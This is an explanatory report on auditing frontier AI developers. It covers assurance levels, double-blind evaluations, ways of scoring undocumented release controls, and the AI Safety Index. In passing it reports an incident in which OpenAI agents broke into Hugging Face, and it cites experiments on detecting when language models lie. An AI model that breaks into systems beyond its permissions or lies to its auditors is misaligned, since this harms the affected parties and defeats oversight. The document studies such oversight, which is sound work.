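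| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; training data and model weights; buildings and staff at short notice | Inspection of hardware, including tests that destroy it; several independent teams; rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year |

The top of the cost range for an AAL-1 audit is close to the $593,800 that the US defence department cited for certifying one small supplier, so cost alone is unlikely to deter a leading AI developer from getting one.

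AAL-1 gives much better evidence about a model than about the company behind it. The assessors run their own tests, which can reveal basic failures in the safeguards and dangerous capabilities that show up under standard methods. They learn about the company's routines mostly from documents and conversations that the company provides. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors at this level take the company's statements largely at face value.

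An AAL-1 assessor would notice if the fictional developer announced a release gate but had no written procedure for it. But an assessor who relies on documents can't tell whether practice matches them, so the gate remains an asserted practice. An AAL-1 audit would also miss secret training runs, any deliberate concealment, and capabilities that take unusual skill to bring out.

Brundage and colleagues give a suitably narrow sample conclusion for AAL-1, in which auditors who had ordinary outside access for three weeks "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This is close to the accountants' limited assurance, which is also worded negatively and based on a small amount of work. Brundage and colleagues concede that other professions might not count such an engagement as an audit, but they include it because it is still better than a company assessing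 itself.

**AAL-2** is the lowest level at which an assessor could establish the release gate as an evidenced practice. Auditors still use the company's documents to orient themselves, but they base their conclusions mainly on direct evidence gathered over months. They also check that the systems they examine are the ones the company actually runs, and verify most or all of the company's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe.

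At this level, auditors can detect sloppiness, differences between policy and practice in the areas they examine, basic security failures and cherry-picked test results. They assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they can miss problems outside their samples, hidden systems, long-running concealment and skilful fraud.

In the sample conclusion for AAL-2, the auditors repeated the company's capability tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". The words "this deployment" matter for a gate that handles 400 updates a year, because AAL-2 doesn't specify how many updates the auditors must check. They could well check all 400, but a reader can't infer that from the level.

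**AAL-3** gives the auditors a lasting presence in the company and puts all its activities in scope. They watch major decisions as the company makes them, and a certificate lapses automatically when something material changes. The auditors should detect most concealment and corner-cutting, as well as large undisclosed training runs if the accounts of computing power are good enough. The sample conclusion is that there were "no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold".

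The remaining risks at AAL-3 are deception that corrupts the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties, and tampering in the hardware supply chain. Auditors at this level have to assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues think a very suspicious party still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

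**AAL-4** is for that suspicious party. Auditors assume that a well-funded company is trying to cheat, so they examine chips as well as records and attack their own verification methods. They should be able to find even relatively small hidden training runs and systems stripped of their safeguards. They could still miss a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in a long-established cryptographic algorithm. The sample conclusion is that hardware checks and cryptographic logs confirm that a company complied with agreed limits on training a model for dangerous purposes, even if it tried to evade them. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China may one day need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety.

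AAL-1 and AAL-2 are therefore mainly for finding honest mistakes and negligence, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 are also for finding lies. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They don't try to settle who should need AAL-3 or AAL-4.

### What one number can hide

Each AAL reflects how much of the company the auditors cover, how deeply they can look, how long they stay, and how well their methods would resist deception. These four increase together in the table, but they need not in practice.

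METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face is hard to place on the scale. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that they worked from roughly 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. Internal records of an incident are AAL-2 evidence, but an AAL-1 audit usually lasts longer than six days and lets the auditor query the model.

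Brundage and colleagues describe the features of AAL-2 as a minimum, which suggests that the weakest ingredient should decide the level. This rule is cautious but discards a lot of information. If each of the four ingredients could independently reach any of four grades, 175 of the 256 possible combinations would be rated AAL-1. Real engagements would not be spread evenly over these combinations, because companies that grant deep access probably tend to grant more time too. Still, a reader who sees "AAL-1" couldn't tell whether the assessment covered everything briefly or very little at length.

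The argument for bundling requirements into levels is that each level is supposed to measure confidence in a conclusion about the whole company. Deep access to one model doesn't justify that confidence if a riskier one is running elsewhere, and a thorough examination soon goes out of date if nobody watches for changes. Brundage and colleagues want each higher level to rule out more of the ways a finding about one part of the company can mislead people about the whole. They also want the effort to fit the risk, since higher levels cost more and expose more sensitive information. Bundling also lets a lawmaker or an insurer ask for "AAL-2" in a single line, whereas a list of separate requirements would give a developer more to bargain over.

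This reasoning is strongest at the top of the scale. A company that wants to hide a training run needs only one place where nobody looks, so excellent access everywhere else can't make up for the gap. But when the aim is to find honest mistakes, one resource can sometimes replace another.

Goyal and colleagues tested such replacements. They simulated auditors with small neural networks and gave them three tasks:

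- estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people
- detecting when a developer has replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different input
- detecting when a language model is lying

The first two tasks used a total of 3,150 small classifiers, and the third used four large language models. For each task, Goyal and colleagues varied how many of the model's internal layers the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large the auditor's own network was.

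Deeper access didn't always bring the largest improvement. Extra queries and computing power helped more with measuring unequal treatment, while access was decisive for detecting replaced answers. For detecting lies, access to one internal layer was crucial, but access to more layers wasn't. When the auditor faced types of lies it hadn't trained on, more computing power still helped, but deeper access was not always better.

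Brundage and colleagues say that auditors need enough computing power, but their levels specify depth of access much more precisely than the number of queries. So for some questions, an auditor with modest access who can run many queries might learn more than one at a higher AAL. The experiments leave out documents, logs and interviews, the main evidence about a release gate, so they don't show what could replace a missing decision record. But they are evidence against assuming that every ingredient must rise for every question.

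A high AAL is also easy to mistake for a good result. A company whose safeguards had failed an AAL-3 audit could still truthfully describe itself as "audited at AAL-3, high assurance", and a reader familiar with the ICO's scale would take that as the best possible result. Anyone who cites the level should therefore also state the audit's finding.

Internal auditors have a few ways of reporting both the quality of a control and their confidence in that assessment. IIA Belgium, the Belgian institute of internal auditors, mentions ratings such as "Medium risk with low confidence" and ratings with an explicit note of what the auditors didn't cover. It also mentions audit teams that withhold their best grade when they have done only limited work. Withholding the best grade prevents undeserved praise, but it mixes quality and confidence, because a middling grade could then mean either a middling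 control or a limited audit.

For the release gate, an assessor could report that all 400 updates were signed before they went live, that repeating 40 reviews produced the same decisions as the officer's, and that nobody had examined changes to filters. Together with an AAL, these findings would take up about three lines and be more useful to a hospital or an insurer than the AAL alone.

### Has AAL-2 arrived?

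In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and pointed to early pilots. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by early to mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly by late 2027. The AAL-2 forecast depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' intellectual property during an audit.

The first of these has made visible progress. In August 2026, AVERI and Google DeepMind tried out an evaluation that kept AVERI's test questions from Google and the weights of Google's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from AVERI. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a developer with access to the test questions to a student who sees the exam questions in advance.

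The two sides first approved the code that would run. The encrypted questions and weights then went into a sealed part of one of Google's computers, where the hardware produced a proof that only the approved code was running. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how the nonprofit's software coordinated the process, first for AVERI and then for Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which supplied its own questions.

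MINT reports several limits. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped to verify the proof, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The test ran on a single graphics processor with one of Google's smaller models. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score.

MINT's view that the method turns AVERI's four-level framework into a working design seems too generous. The pilot protected test questions and model weights, which is useful at any level. But the evidence that separates AAL-2 from AAL-1 includes decision records, incident files and staff interviews, and a sealed computer can't keep an interview confidential. For such evidence, developers and auditors still need contracts, secure rooms and some trust.

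Standard methods have come more slowly. In September 2026 NPR found that outside evaluators still had no uniform set of rules. The same month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). California's governor asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether the state should define an adequate AI audit.

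The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published a voluntary standard called AEF-1, a checklist with which evaluators can show that they had a basic degree of independence, access and transparency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* points out that AEF-1 doesn't require access to a developer's staff, its underlying code or the process by which it builds its systems. An evaluation could therefore meet AEF-1 and still fall well short of AAL-2.

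Some of the work that AAL-2 calls for has nevertheless begun. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies use them. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls that exercise a pilot and asks for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to assessors. The forecast was probably about right on when assessors could start such work, but too early on when they would use a common method.

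No published audit of an AI developer appears to state an AAL. In October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* still treated the levels as a proposal, though one with the most expansive known scope for an audit. Nobody has therefore had to decide in public where a mixed case belongs, and two competent assessors could easily assign different levels to METR's six days at OpenAI.

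## Controls that exist without documentation

AAL-2 audits rely on release checklists, escalation logs and decision records. A developer may have none of these even for a control that works well, because people can follow a routine for years without writing anything down. The assessor then has to decide how the missing records should affect the rating, and assessors in different industries have decided this differently.

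### Four situations an assessor may face

Suppose an assessor asks the fictional developer for the written rule behind its release gate and for the year's sign-off records. The table shows four situations in which an assessor who relied only on the developer's documents would reach the wrong conclusion or no conclusion.

| Situation | At the release gate | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Practised but unwritten | The officer approves every update in the release system, which stores the approvals, but nobody has ever written down the rule | The policy |
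| Described but unrecorded | Staff explain that the officer approves updates aloud at a morning meeting, where nobody takes notes | The records |
| Recorded but withheld | The developer says it has a full set of sign-offs and declines to show them | The assessor's access |
| Written but not followed | A detailed policy describes the gate, and updates go live without the officer | The control |

An unwritten approval gate that leaves records is the easiest to test, because the assessor can compare approvals with go-live times, as with a documented gate. But the developer first has to specify what the gate covers, since there is no written rule. If approvals are only spoken, the assessor can observe only future approval meetings.

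An unwritten rule can be hard to tell from no rule at all. HITRUST (2020), a US organisation that certifies how companies protect sensitive data, suggests two tests in its guide *Evaluating Control Maturity Using the HITRUST Approach*. Staff must understand what management expects and do it consistently. In the guide's example, a company has no written policy on reporting security problems anonymously. It has an unwritten policy if everyone the assessor interviews describes the same online portal and the portal exists, but no policy if most employees aren't sure whether there is any such channel.

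To check the release gate, an assessor could ask six engineers separately about the last update each released. If their accounts of the officer's approval matched, that would suggest the approval was routine, although it wouldn't show that the officer approved every update.

A written policy doesn't prove that staff follow it, and a document's title can misrepresent its contents. In an example from HITRUST's guide, a company gets no credit for procedures because its "Mobile Device Policies and Procedures" document contained none and its staff disagreed about what to do when encrypting a device wasn't practical.

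AI developers' published accounts of their own lapses contain only a mild example of a documentation gap. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the tasks its policy specified for testing how well models work autonomously. It considered the new tests better but had not updated the policy, which was ambiguous about whether an update was required. An assessor comparing the policy with the tests would have found a mismatch, even though the testing had taken place. Anthropic didn't report any missing records, but it concluded that it needed to track its compliance better.

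### Why an unwritten control is weaker

Writing a control down also makes it work better. An unwritten gate depends on the people who know about it. When the officer leaves, a successor may decide that small updates don't need approval, and nobody can point to a rule against it. The HITRUST (2023) scoring rubric calls for documented procedures detailed enough for a knowledgeable and qualified person to carry out. A developer could test this by giving the release procedure to an engineer from another team.

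Unwritten controls can also vary between parts of a company. In one of HITRUST's invented examples, a company's fire policy requires extinguishers in its two data centres but doesn't mention fire detectors. One data centre has detectors in its ceilings and floors, and the other has none. Similarly, a developer's chatbot team might always wait for the officer while its coding-tool team doesn't know the gate exists.

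A developer that keeps no records can't show that the gate operated last month or work out why it failed. If a dangerous update reaches users, the company's own investigators won't know whether the officer misread the test results or never saw them. A misreading calls for better training or clearer results, but if the officer never saw the results, the company needs a gate that people can't bypass.

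Little direct evidence shows how much documentation itself improves safety. HITRUST cites a Forrester Consulting finding that organisations with the most mature system access controls had about half as many breaches as those with the least mature. But another company, Centrify, commissioned that research, and maturity involves much more than paperwork. Well-run companies probably have fewer breaches and better documentation for the same reasons.

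Documentation matters less when software enforces the control. Code that refuses unsigned updates applies the same rule whoever is on duty. HITRUST allows assessors to test an automated control once, provided they check its settings and confirm that the system follows them. For a control that people perform as needed, the minimum is 25 tests once it has been performed 250 times. An automated control's settings partly replace the written rule, though they don't specify who may change them.

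### Looking for substitute evidence

Auditors of company accounts must look for another source of evidence before they report a gap. Under the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, an audit is not limited if auditors cannot carry out one procedure but get enough suitable evidence from alternative ones.

HITRUST similarly tells its assessors to check unwritten policies by interviewing the people who own the control, carry it out or are affected by it, and then watching how staff work. For the release gate, an assessor could attend the morning meeting for two weeks. Test servers may also show when the safety tests finished, and old chat messages may show the officer asking about the results.

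An assessor could get evidence about release decisions that nobody recorded by rerunning the safety tests on stored copies of 20 released models. If three of them clearly miss the developer's thresholds, the gate failed for those three, even if staff remember it working. If all 20 pass, the result is ambiguous, because a developer whose updates all happened to be safe would get the same result without a gate.

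The assessor can also ask the developer to start keeping records, then return later. HITRUST requires a new or repaired control to operate for 90 days, and a new policy or procedure to exist for 60 days, before an assessor tests it. These waiting periods prevent a company from getting credit for a policy it wrote just before the assessment.

At 400 updates a year, 90 days would produce about 99 recorded releases. A script could check all of them, but HITRUST's minimum sample for that number is 10. Even if all 10 had gone through the gate, the formula for clean samples gives an upper bound of about 26% on the share of updates that could have skipped it.

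Looking for substitute evidence is the fairest way to treat developers whose practice is better than their record-keeping, and it can uncover facts that no scoring rule would. It is also slow and expensive, and new records can't show that the gate worked last year. If the developer's claim covers the whole year, the assessor can confirm it only for the 90 days and has to report the earlier months as untested.

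### Counting the control as absent

A simpler approach is to give no credit for anything the developer can't document. The US defence department comes close to this with its contractors. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, part of the federal regulations, a security requirement counts as met only if final evidence supports it, so assessors can't accept drafts or unapproved policies. If the fictional developer's release policy were still "draft 7", it would earn no credit, even if the officer had followed it exactly.

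A missing security plan has harsher consequences because it rules out any score. Under the Department of Defense's scoring method (DoD, 2020), assessors then report that the assessment "could not be completed", whereas a contractor with every control absent would receive the lowest possible score. They also report that the contractor has failed to comply with its contract terms.

The rule is easy to apply, and an officer can't persuade an assessor to waive it. It also gives developers a strong reason to document their controls. This need not take much work, because NIST (2018) prescribes no format or level of detail for security plans. A developer could probably describe its release gate in a page or two.

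Rating a control as absent because it is undocumented may produce a false rating. If an assessor watches an officer stop an update and then reports that the developer has no release gate, readers will believe something the assessor knows is wrong. A careful developer with poor records would also get the same rating as a reckless one.

Strict documentation rules can also give too much credit for descriptions. Under the defence rules, a lasting exception, such as special equipment that can't meet a requirement, counts as met if the contractor's security plan describes it and any mitigations. Such exceptions may be sensible, but describing the equipment doesn't make it more secure.

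Counting the gate as absent is easiest to defend when the record is part of the control. For example, if the developer promises a *signed* approval for every update, a spoken approval breaks that promise. Counting the gate as absent is much harder to defend when the developer promises only that an officer reviews the tests.

### Giving partial credit

HITRUST scores each requirement on five levels, which it adapted from a model that NIST has since archived. NIST's *Security Maturity Levels* names the originals as policy, procedures, implementation, test and integration. HITRUST's versions, and their maximum points, are:

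- **Policy (15):** Management has stated what staff must do.
- **Procedure (20):** Instructions explain how to do it.
- **Implemented (40):** Staff or systems actually do it.
- **Measured (10):** The company checks whether the control keeps working.
- **Managed (15):** The company corrects the problems those checks reveal.

For each level, the assessor awards 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the points. HITRUST's guide gives the example of a hospital that requires encryption on all portable devices but hasn't dealt with a few Mac laptops because its researchers objected. The policy is complete and earns all 15 of its points. Procedures earn 15 points and implementation earns 30, three-quarters of the maximum for each. The hospital's software can report which devices are encrypted, but its leaders have lost interest, so measurement earns 2.5 points, a quarter of its maximum, and management earns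 none. The total is 62.5, although the guide misprints it as 62.25.

The table applies the weights to the release gate. The 2023 rubric gives an unwritten policy or procedure up to a quarter of its points if staff understand it well and follow it consistently.

| Release gate | Policy | Procedure | Implemented | Measured | Managed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written and practised, but never measured | 15 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
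| Practised and unwritten, with HITRUST's credit for unwritten rules | 3.75 | 5 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 48.75 |
| Practised and unwritten, without that credit | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Written and never practised | 15 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

A company with no documents can't score above 48.75 under HITRUST, because it recognises a measurement only if documents support it and gives no points for management without measurement.

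Partial credit rewards a developer for having a working gate and still gives it a reason to document the gate. A developer that wrote a proper policy and procedure for its unwritten gate would raise its score from 48.75 to 75. Under the defence department's approach, a developer whose practice is good but unwritten looks no better than one that does nothing.

But the weights are a matter of judgement, and they affect the results a great deal. Until the end of 2019, HITRUST used 25, 25, 25, 15 and 10. Under those weights, a policy and procedure that nobody followed scored 50, twice as much as a fully implemented control with no documentation. When it announced the change, HITRUST explained that mature organisations prioritise implementing and operating controls. That is a good reason to give practice more weight, but it doesn't show that 40 is the right number.

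Even under the new weights, if unwritten rules earn no credit, a gate that is fully in use but undocumented scores only 5 points more than one that exists only on paper. Only the gate in use could stop a dangerous model. Very different gates can also get the same total. Suppose a developer has a complete policy and a mostly complete procedure but operates the gate in only about a quarter of its products, and earns half the points for measurement and a quarter for management. It scores 15 + 15 + 10 + 5 + 3.75 = 48.75, the same as an unwritten gate that covers every product. Publishing the five scores beside the total would let readers see the difference.

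According to HITRUST's handbook, two of its three types of assessment score only implementation, so an undocumented gate could get full marks in either of them. The same gate could get at most 48.75 in the third, even though the officer does the same thing.

Partial credit also works better for unwritten rules than for missing records. HITRUST requires assessors to keep evidence for each item in their sample. If approvals are only spoken, assessors may have nothing to sample, so the 40 points for implementation would also be in doubt.

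### Reporting a limitation

Assessors can report missing evidence without turning it into a score. Financial auditors report it as a scope limitation, a statement that they couldn't obtain evidence they needed for a conclusion. For example, a fire may have destroyed the company's records, the auditors may have started too late to watch the annual stock count, or managers may have refused access.

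Under the auditing standard on modified opinions, auditors treat limitations separately from faults they have found, and judge how far either problem extends. A problem is "pervasive" if it isn't confined to particular items, affects or could affect a substantial part of the accounts, or concerns disclosures that are fundamental to understanding them. The table lists the standard's four outcomes, with examples for the developer's statement about its release gate.

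| | Important but not pervasive | Important and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| **The assessor found that the statement is wrong** | **Qualified opinion:** the gate worked, except that urgent repairs went live unsigned | **Adverse opinion:** the statement is wrong, because staff routinely released updates before the officer had signed |
| **The assessor could not get enough evidence** | **Qualified opinion:** the gate worked, except possibly in March, when a server failure destroyed the records | **Disclaimer of opinion:** the assessor gives no opinion, because the developer kept no records all year |

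A policy that nobody follows belongs in the top row because the assessor has evidence that the developer's statement is wrong. Unrecorded approvals and withheld records belong in the bottom row unless the assessor finds other evidence.

A qualified opinion can therefore mean a known fault or a gap in the evidence. The auditor writes "except for the effects" for a fault and "except for the possible effects" for a gap. If a rating showed only "qualified", readers couldn't tell which one the assessor meant.

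The standard also has rules against vague or flattering reports. Auditors must explain why they couldn't get the evidence. Even if they disclaim an opinion, they must describe any other matter that would have led them to modify their opinion. They generally can't combine a disclaimer on the accounts as a whole with a clean opinion on one part of them.

Assessors would need to apply that last rule carefully to AI developers. A hospital would want to know that a model's misuse classifiers passed a thorough test, even if the release records were missing. An assessor could report on each control separately and give no overall opinion. But if the assessor disclaimed an opinion on the developer's safety as a whole, a prominent "pass" for the classifiers could mislead readers.

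A scope limitation is accurate because it doesn't go beyond what the assessor knows, but it may not help a reader who has to make a decision. An insurer still has to set a price after reading "no opinion", and people outside accounting may not realise how serious a disclaimer is. A developer that knows its gate is broken would much rather have a disclaimer than an adverse opinion, so it has a reason to keep poor records or withhold good ones.

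### How much missing documents lower the odds

If an assessor finds no documents for a gate, the gate may still exist. How likely that is depends on how often real controls have documents.

Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the control exists. Let *d* be the share of real controls for which an assessor finds documents, and *f* the share of non-existent controls for which an assessor finds documents anyway. If the assessor finds nothing, the probability that the control exists is:

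*p* × (1 − *d*) / (*p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*))

Suppose the reader starts with a probability of 0.6 that the developer has the control, and assessors find documents for 90% of controls that exist and 10% of those that don't. Out of 100 developers like this one, 60 have the control, and 6 of them have no documents. The other 40 don't have it, and 36 of them have no documents. So only 6 of the 42 developers without documents have the control, and finding no documents lowers the probability from 0.6 to about 0.14.

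If only 40% of real controls are documented, 36 of the 60 developers with the control have no documents. Another 36 developers have neither the control nor documents, so the probability that a developer without documents has the control falls only from 0.6 to 0.5. The table adds a case in which documents are easy to produce without the control. All the numbers are invented, and each case starts from a probability of 0.6.

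| Assumption | Real controls with documents | Non-existent controls with documents | Probability if documents are missing | Probability if the assessor finds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping is normal | 90% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Record-keeping is uncommon | 40% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Documents are easy to produce without the control | 90% | 50% | 0.23 | 0.73 |

Missing records are therefore most informative where record-keeping is normal. If a developer runs its safety tests on its own servers, the tests will almost certainly leave logs, so a complete lack of logs for an update is strong evidence that nobody tested it. Missing minutes are much weaker evidence that a meeting didn't take place, because plenty of meetings have no minutes.

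The last row of the table applies more to written policies than to sign-off records. Anyone can write a policy for a gate that doesn't exist, but inventing 400 dated approvals that match the server logs is a lot of work and amounts to fraud. A policy should therefore raise a reader's confidence less than the approvals would.

The calculation also assumes a competent search. If the assessor finds only half of the documents that exist, the probability in the first example falls only to about 0.46 instead of 0.14. This matters for ratings based only on public information, because a developer may keep excellent records and publish none of them.

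Assessors can make missing documentation more informative over time. If they announce this year which release records they will ask for next year, a developer with a working release gate has little excuse for not having them. Legal duties to keep records have a similar effect.

### When the developer refuses

A developer's choice to withhold its records may itself be evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access "without adequate justification". For the release gate, the assessor would take an unjustified refusal as a sign that the records would have shown unsigned updates. Brundage and colleagues also want a fair process for arbitrating disputes between auditors and companies.

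They present this as established practice and cite *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* as an example, but the standard doesn't go that far. When managers restrict an audit in a way that could affect the audit opinion, the auditor must ask them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee the company, normally its board, and looks for other evidence.

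If that search fails and the possible effects are limited, the auditor gives a qualified opinion. If the effects could be pervasive, the auditor withdraws where possible and otherwise disclaims an opinion. A refusal alone cannot lead to an adverse opinion, which requires sufficient evidence that the accounts are wrong. The auditor may still reconsider the risk of fraud and whether to keep working for the company.

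The proposal addresses a weakness of disclaimers. If a refusal leads only to "no opinion", a developer with a broken gate does better by refusing than by cooperating. An adverse inference removes most of that advantage. It also helps honest developers, who can set themselves apart by opening their files.

A refusal is weaker evidence of a broken gate when developers with good records often refuse too. Suppose half of the developers with a broken gate would refuse, and the reader again starts with a 0.6 probability that the gate works. If the assessor offers to read the records in a secure room on the developer's premises, perhaps only 5% of developers with a working gate would refuse. A refusal then lowers the probability of a working gate to about 0.13. If the assessor wants copies of everything by email, perhaps 40% of developers with a working gate would refuse, and a refusal lowers the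 probability only to about 0.55.

An assessor should therefore offer a safe way to share the records before drawing conclusions from a refusal. Brundage and colleagues describe several, including monitored devices, work on company premises and small teams under strict confidentiality agreements. Each makes security a weaker excuse for refusing. Privacy law can still restrict access to certain data, and export controls can still prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

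Refusing to publish is also much weaker evidence than refusing to show records to an assessor in confidence. Companies may get little credit for publishing a good policy and may worry that critics will misread it, but neither is a good reason to withhold it from an assessor who has promised not to share it.

The biggest risk of adverse inference is giving assessors too much power. An assessor could ask for every message the safety team has sent and treat a reasonable objection as an admission of fault. An independent arbitrator would help, but would need to understand the technology and the security risks, and to decide before the rating was out of date.

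Even a justified inference from a refusal should stay narrow. A developer's refusal to show its sign-off records is evidence about its release gate, but much weaker evidence about how it protects its model weights. The assessor should also report the refusal separately from the inference, as in this example: "The developer declined to show sign-off records, even in a secure room, and gave no reason. We therefore assume that some updates went live unsigned." A reader who knows of a good reason for the refusal can then reject the assumption and still use the rest of the report.

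## Ratings built from public information

Organisations that rate AI developers from outside usually have no right to ask for files, so they work from published policies, system cards, research papers, news reports and sometimes a questionnaire. An assessor who can ask for a file learns something about the developer even from a refusal. When a company has published nothing about a control, outside raters may score it as absent, leave it out of the rating, or let expert reviewers decide how to interpret the missing information.

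### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the broadest of these ratings. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index about twice a year. The July 2026 edition grades nine companies from the United States, China and Europe.

The institute's staff chose 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Some are matters of public record, such as whether a company has signed the European Union's code of practice. Others need judgement, such as whether employees feel safe reporting concerns. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a political position and not a safety control.

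The staff then gathered evidence available up to June 3, 2026. They preferred companies' own documents and used investigative journalism for practices companies had not disclosed. They also emailed each company a survey of 35 questions (34 by the survey's own count), nearly half of them about whistleblowing. Companies could skip any question.

Seven outside experts received the evidence and the survey answers. Each graded the domains closest to their field, from A+ to F, and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The table shows the overall results and those for two of the domains.

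| Company | Answered the survey | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | F | D |
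| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The index gives OpenAI a C+ in its text but a C in its scorecard. A C+ is worth 2.3, so the C fits a score just under that.

Averaging makes a grade less dependent on any one reviewer, but it hides disagreement. An A and an F average to 2.0, the same as two Cs, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. Reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which had published little about whistleblowing. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there. All three companies got an F for governance.

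The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. It also finds it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation, because companies control what they disclose.

The index does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, since they rarely publish the details. Leaving this out avoids penalizing companies for reasonable secrecy. But a developer that keeps its weights on a badly protected server could get the same grade as one with excellent security, and a reader of the overall score wouldn't know that weight security had not been assessed.

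### Why the companies that answered came out on top

The five companies that answered the survey hold the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the scores, the probability of this would be 1 in 126.

Companies with better safety practices may also disclose more. A company with a large safety team has more to report and more people to report it, and a company with nothing to show has little reason to reply. The other explanation is that not answering the survey lowers a company's grade, both because answering is one of the 37 indicators and because reviewers have less to credit without a reply.

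The survey indicator probably has little direct effect on the overall score, because it is one of ten indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted those ten equally, moving from an F to an A+ on this indicator would add about 0.07 to the overall score. That could have decided fifth place, where Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, but it would have left xAI far behind Meta.

The indirect effect could be larger. Meta does not publish its full whistleblowing policy, for example, but it described the policy in the survey, and reviewers gave some credit for that. They would have had much less information if Meta had not described it.

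The grades for current harms allow a rough comparison of the explanations. They rely heavily on outsiders' safety tests of the companies' models and on publicly reported incidents, so a company's silence should affect them less. Converted to numbers, these grades average about 1.8 for the companies that answered and 0.6 for those that didn't. The gap of 1.2 is about the same as the gap in overall scores. If silence were the main cause of the low grades, the gap should have been narrower for current harms.

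This is weak evidence that companies with better practice also disclose more, because there are only nine companies and reviewers' impressions in one domain may affect their ratings in another. Meta, which answered, also did worse on current harms than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

A lack of published information may also mean different things in different countries. American developers often publish voluntary commitments, while Chinese developers are governed mainly by binding rules and by official standards that serve as practical benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute therefore gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and warned that Chinese developers may make few voluntary commitments partly because of what regulators there expect.

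Answering a survey question can also harm a company, because reviewers can criticise the answer, which they can't do if the company skips the question. OpenAI disclosed in the survey that outside testers finished their work on its model only after the company had used it widely internally. The index now recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before it begins.

### "Substantially implemented", according to the company

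One indicator tracks the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks. The index records whether each company signed, whether it published a framework and how far it has put the framework into practice.

In the November 2025 version, the Future of Life Institute listed the frameworks of Anthropic and xAI as "substantially implemented", meaning that most of their policies, processes and safeguards were fully operational. The source listed for these entries is the companies' own survey responses. The table compares the entries with those in the July 2026 edition.

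| Company | Entry in November 2025 | Company's answer in the 2026 survey | Entry in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | In progress | In progress | In progress |
| Google DeepMind | Published, extent unclear | Fully implemented | In progress |
| Meta | Published, extent unclear | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented |
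| xAI | Substantially implemented | No answer | In progress |
| Z.ai | Published, in progress | No framework published | No framework published |

"Substantially implemented" is an option in a multiple-choice question. When a company ticks it, that wording can go into the reviewers' evidence and look much like a finding, even though the company has only asserted the practice. The 2026 survey also asks companies that choose this option to name anything they have not yet implemented. Anthropic and Meta did not name anything in their published answers.

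xAI's entry got worse in the edition for which it sent no survey response. It had also updated its framework, so the new entry may reflect unfinished work, or just the missing answer. Google DeepMind's entry doesn't match its answer at all, and the index doesn't explain why. Z.ai went from having a published framework to having none, which suggests that the earlier entry was wrong.

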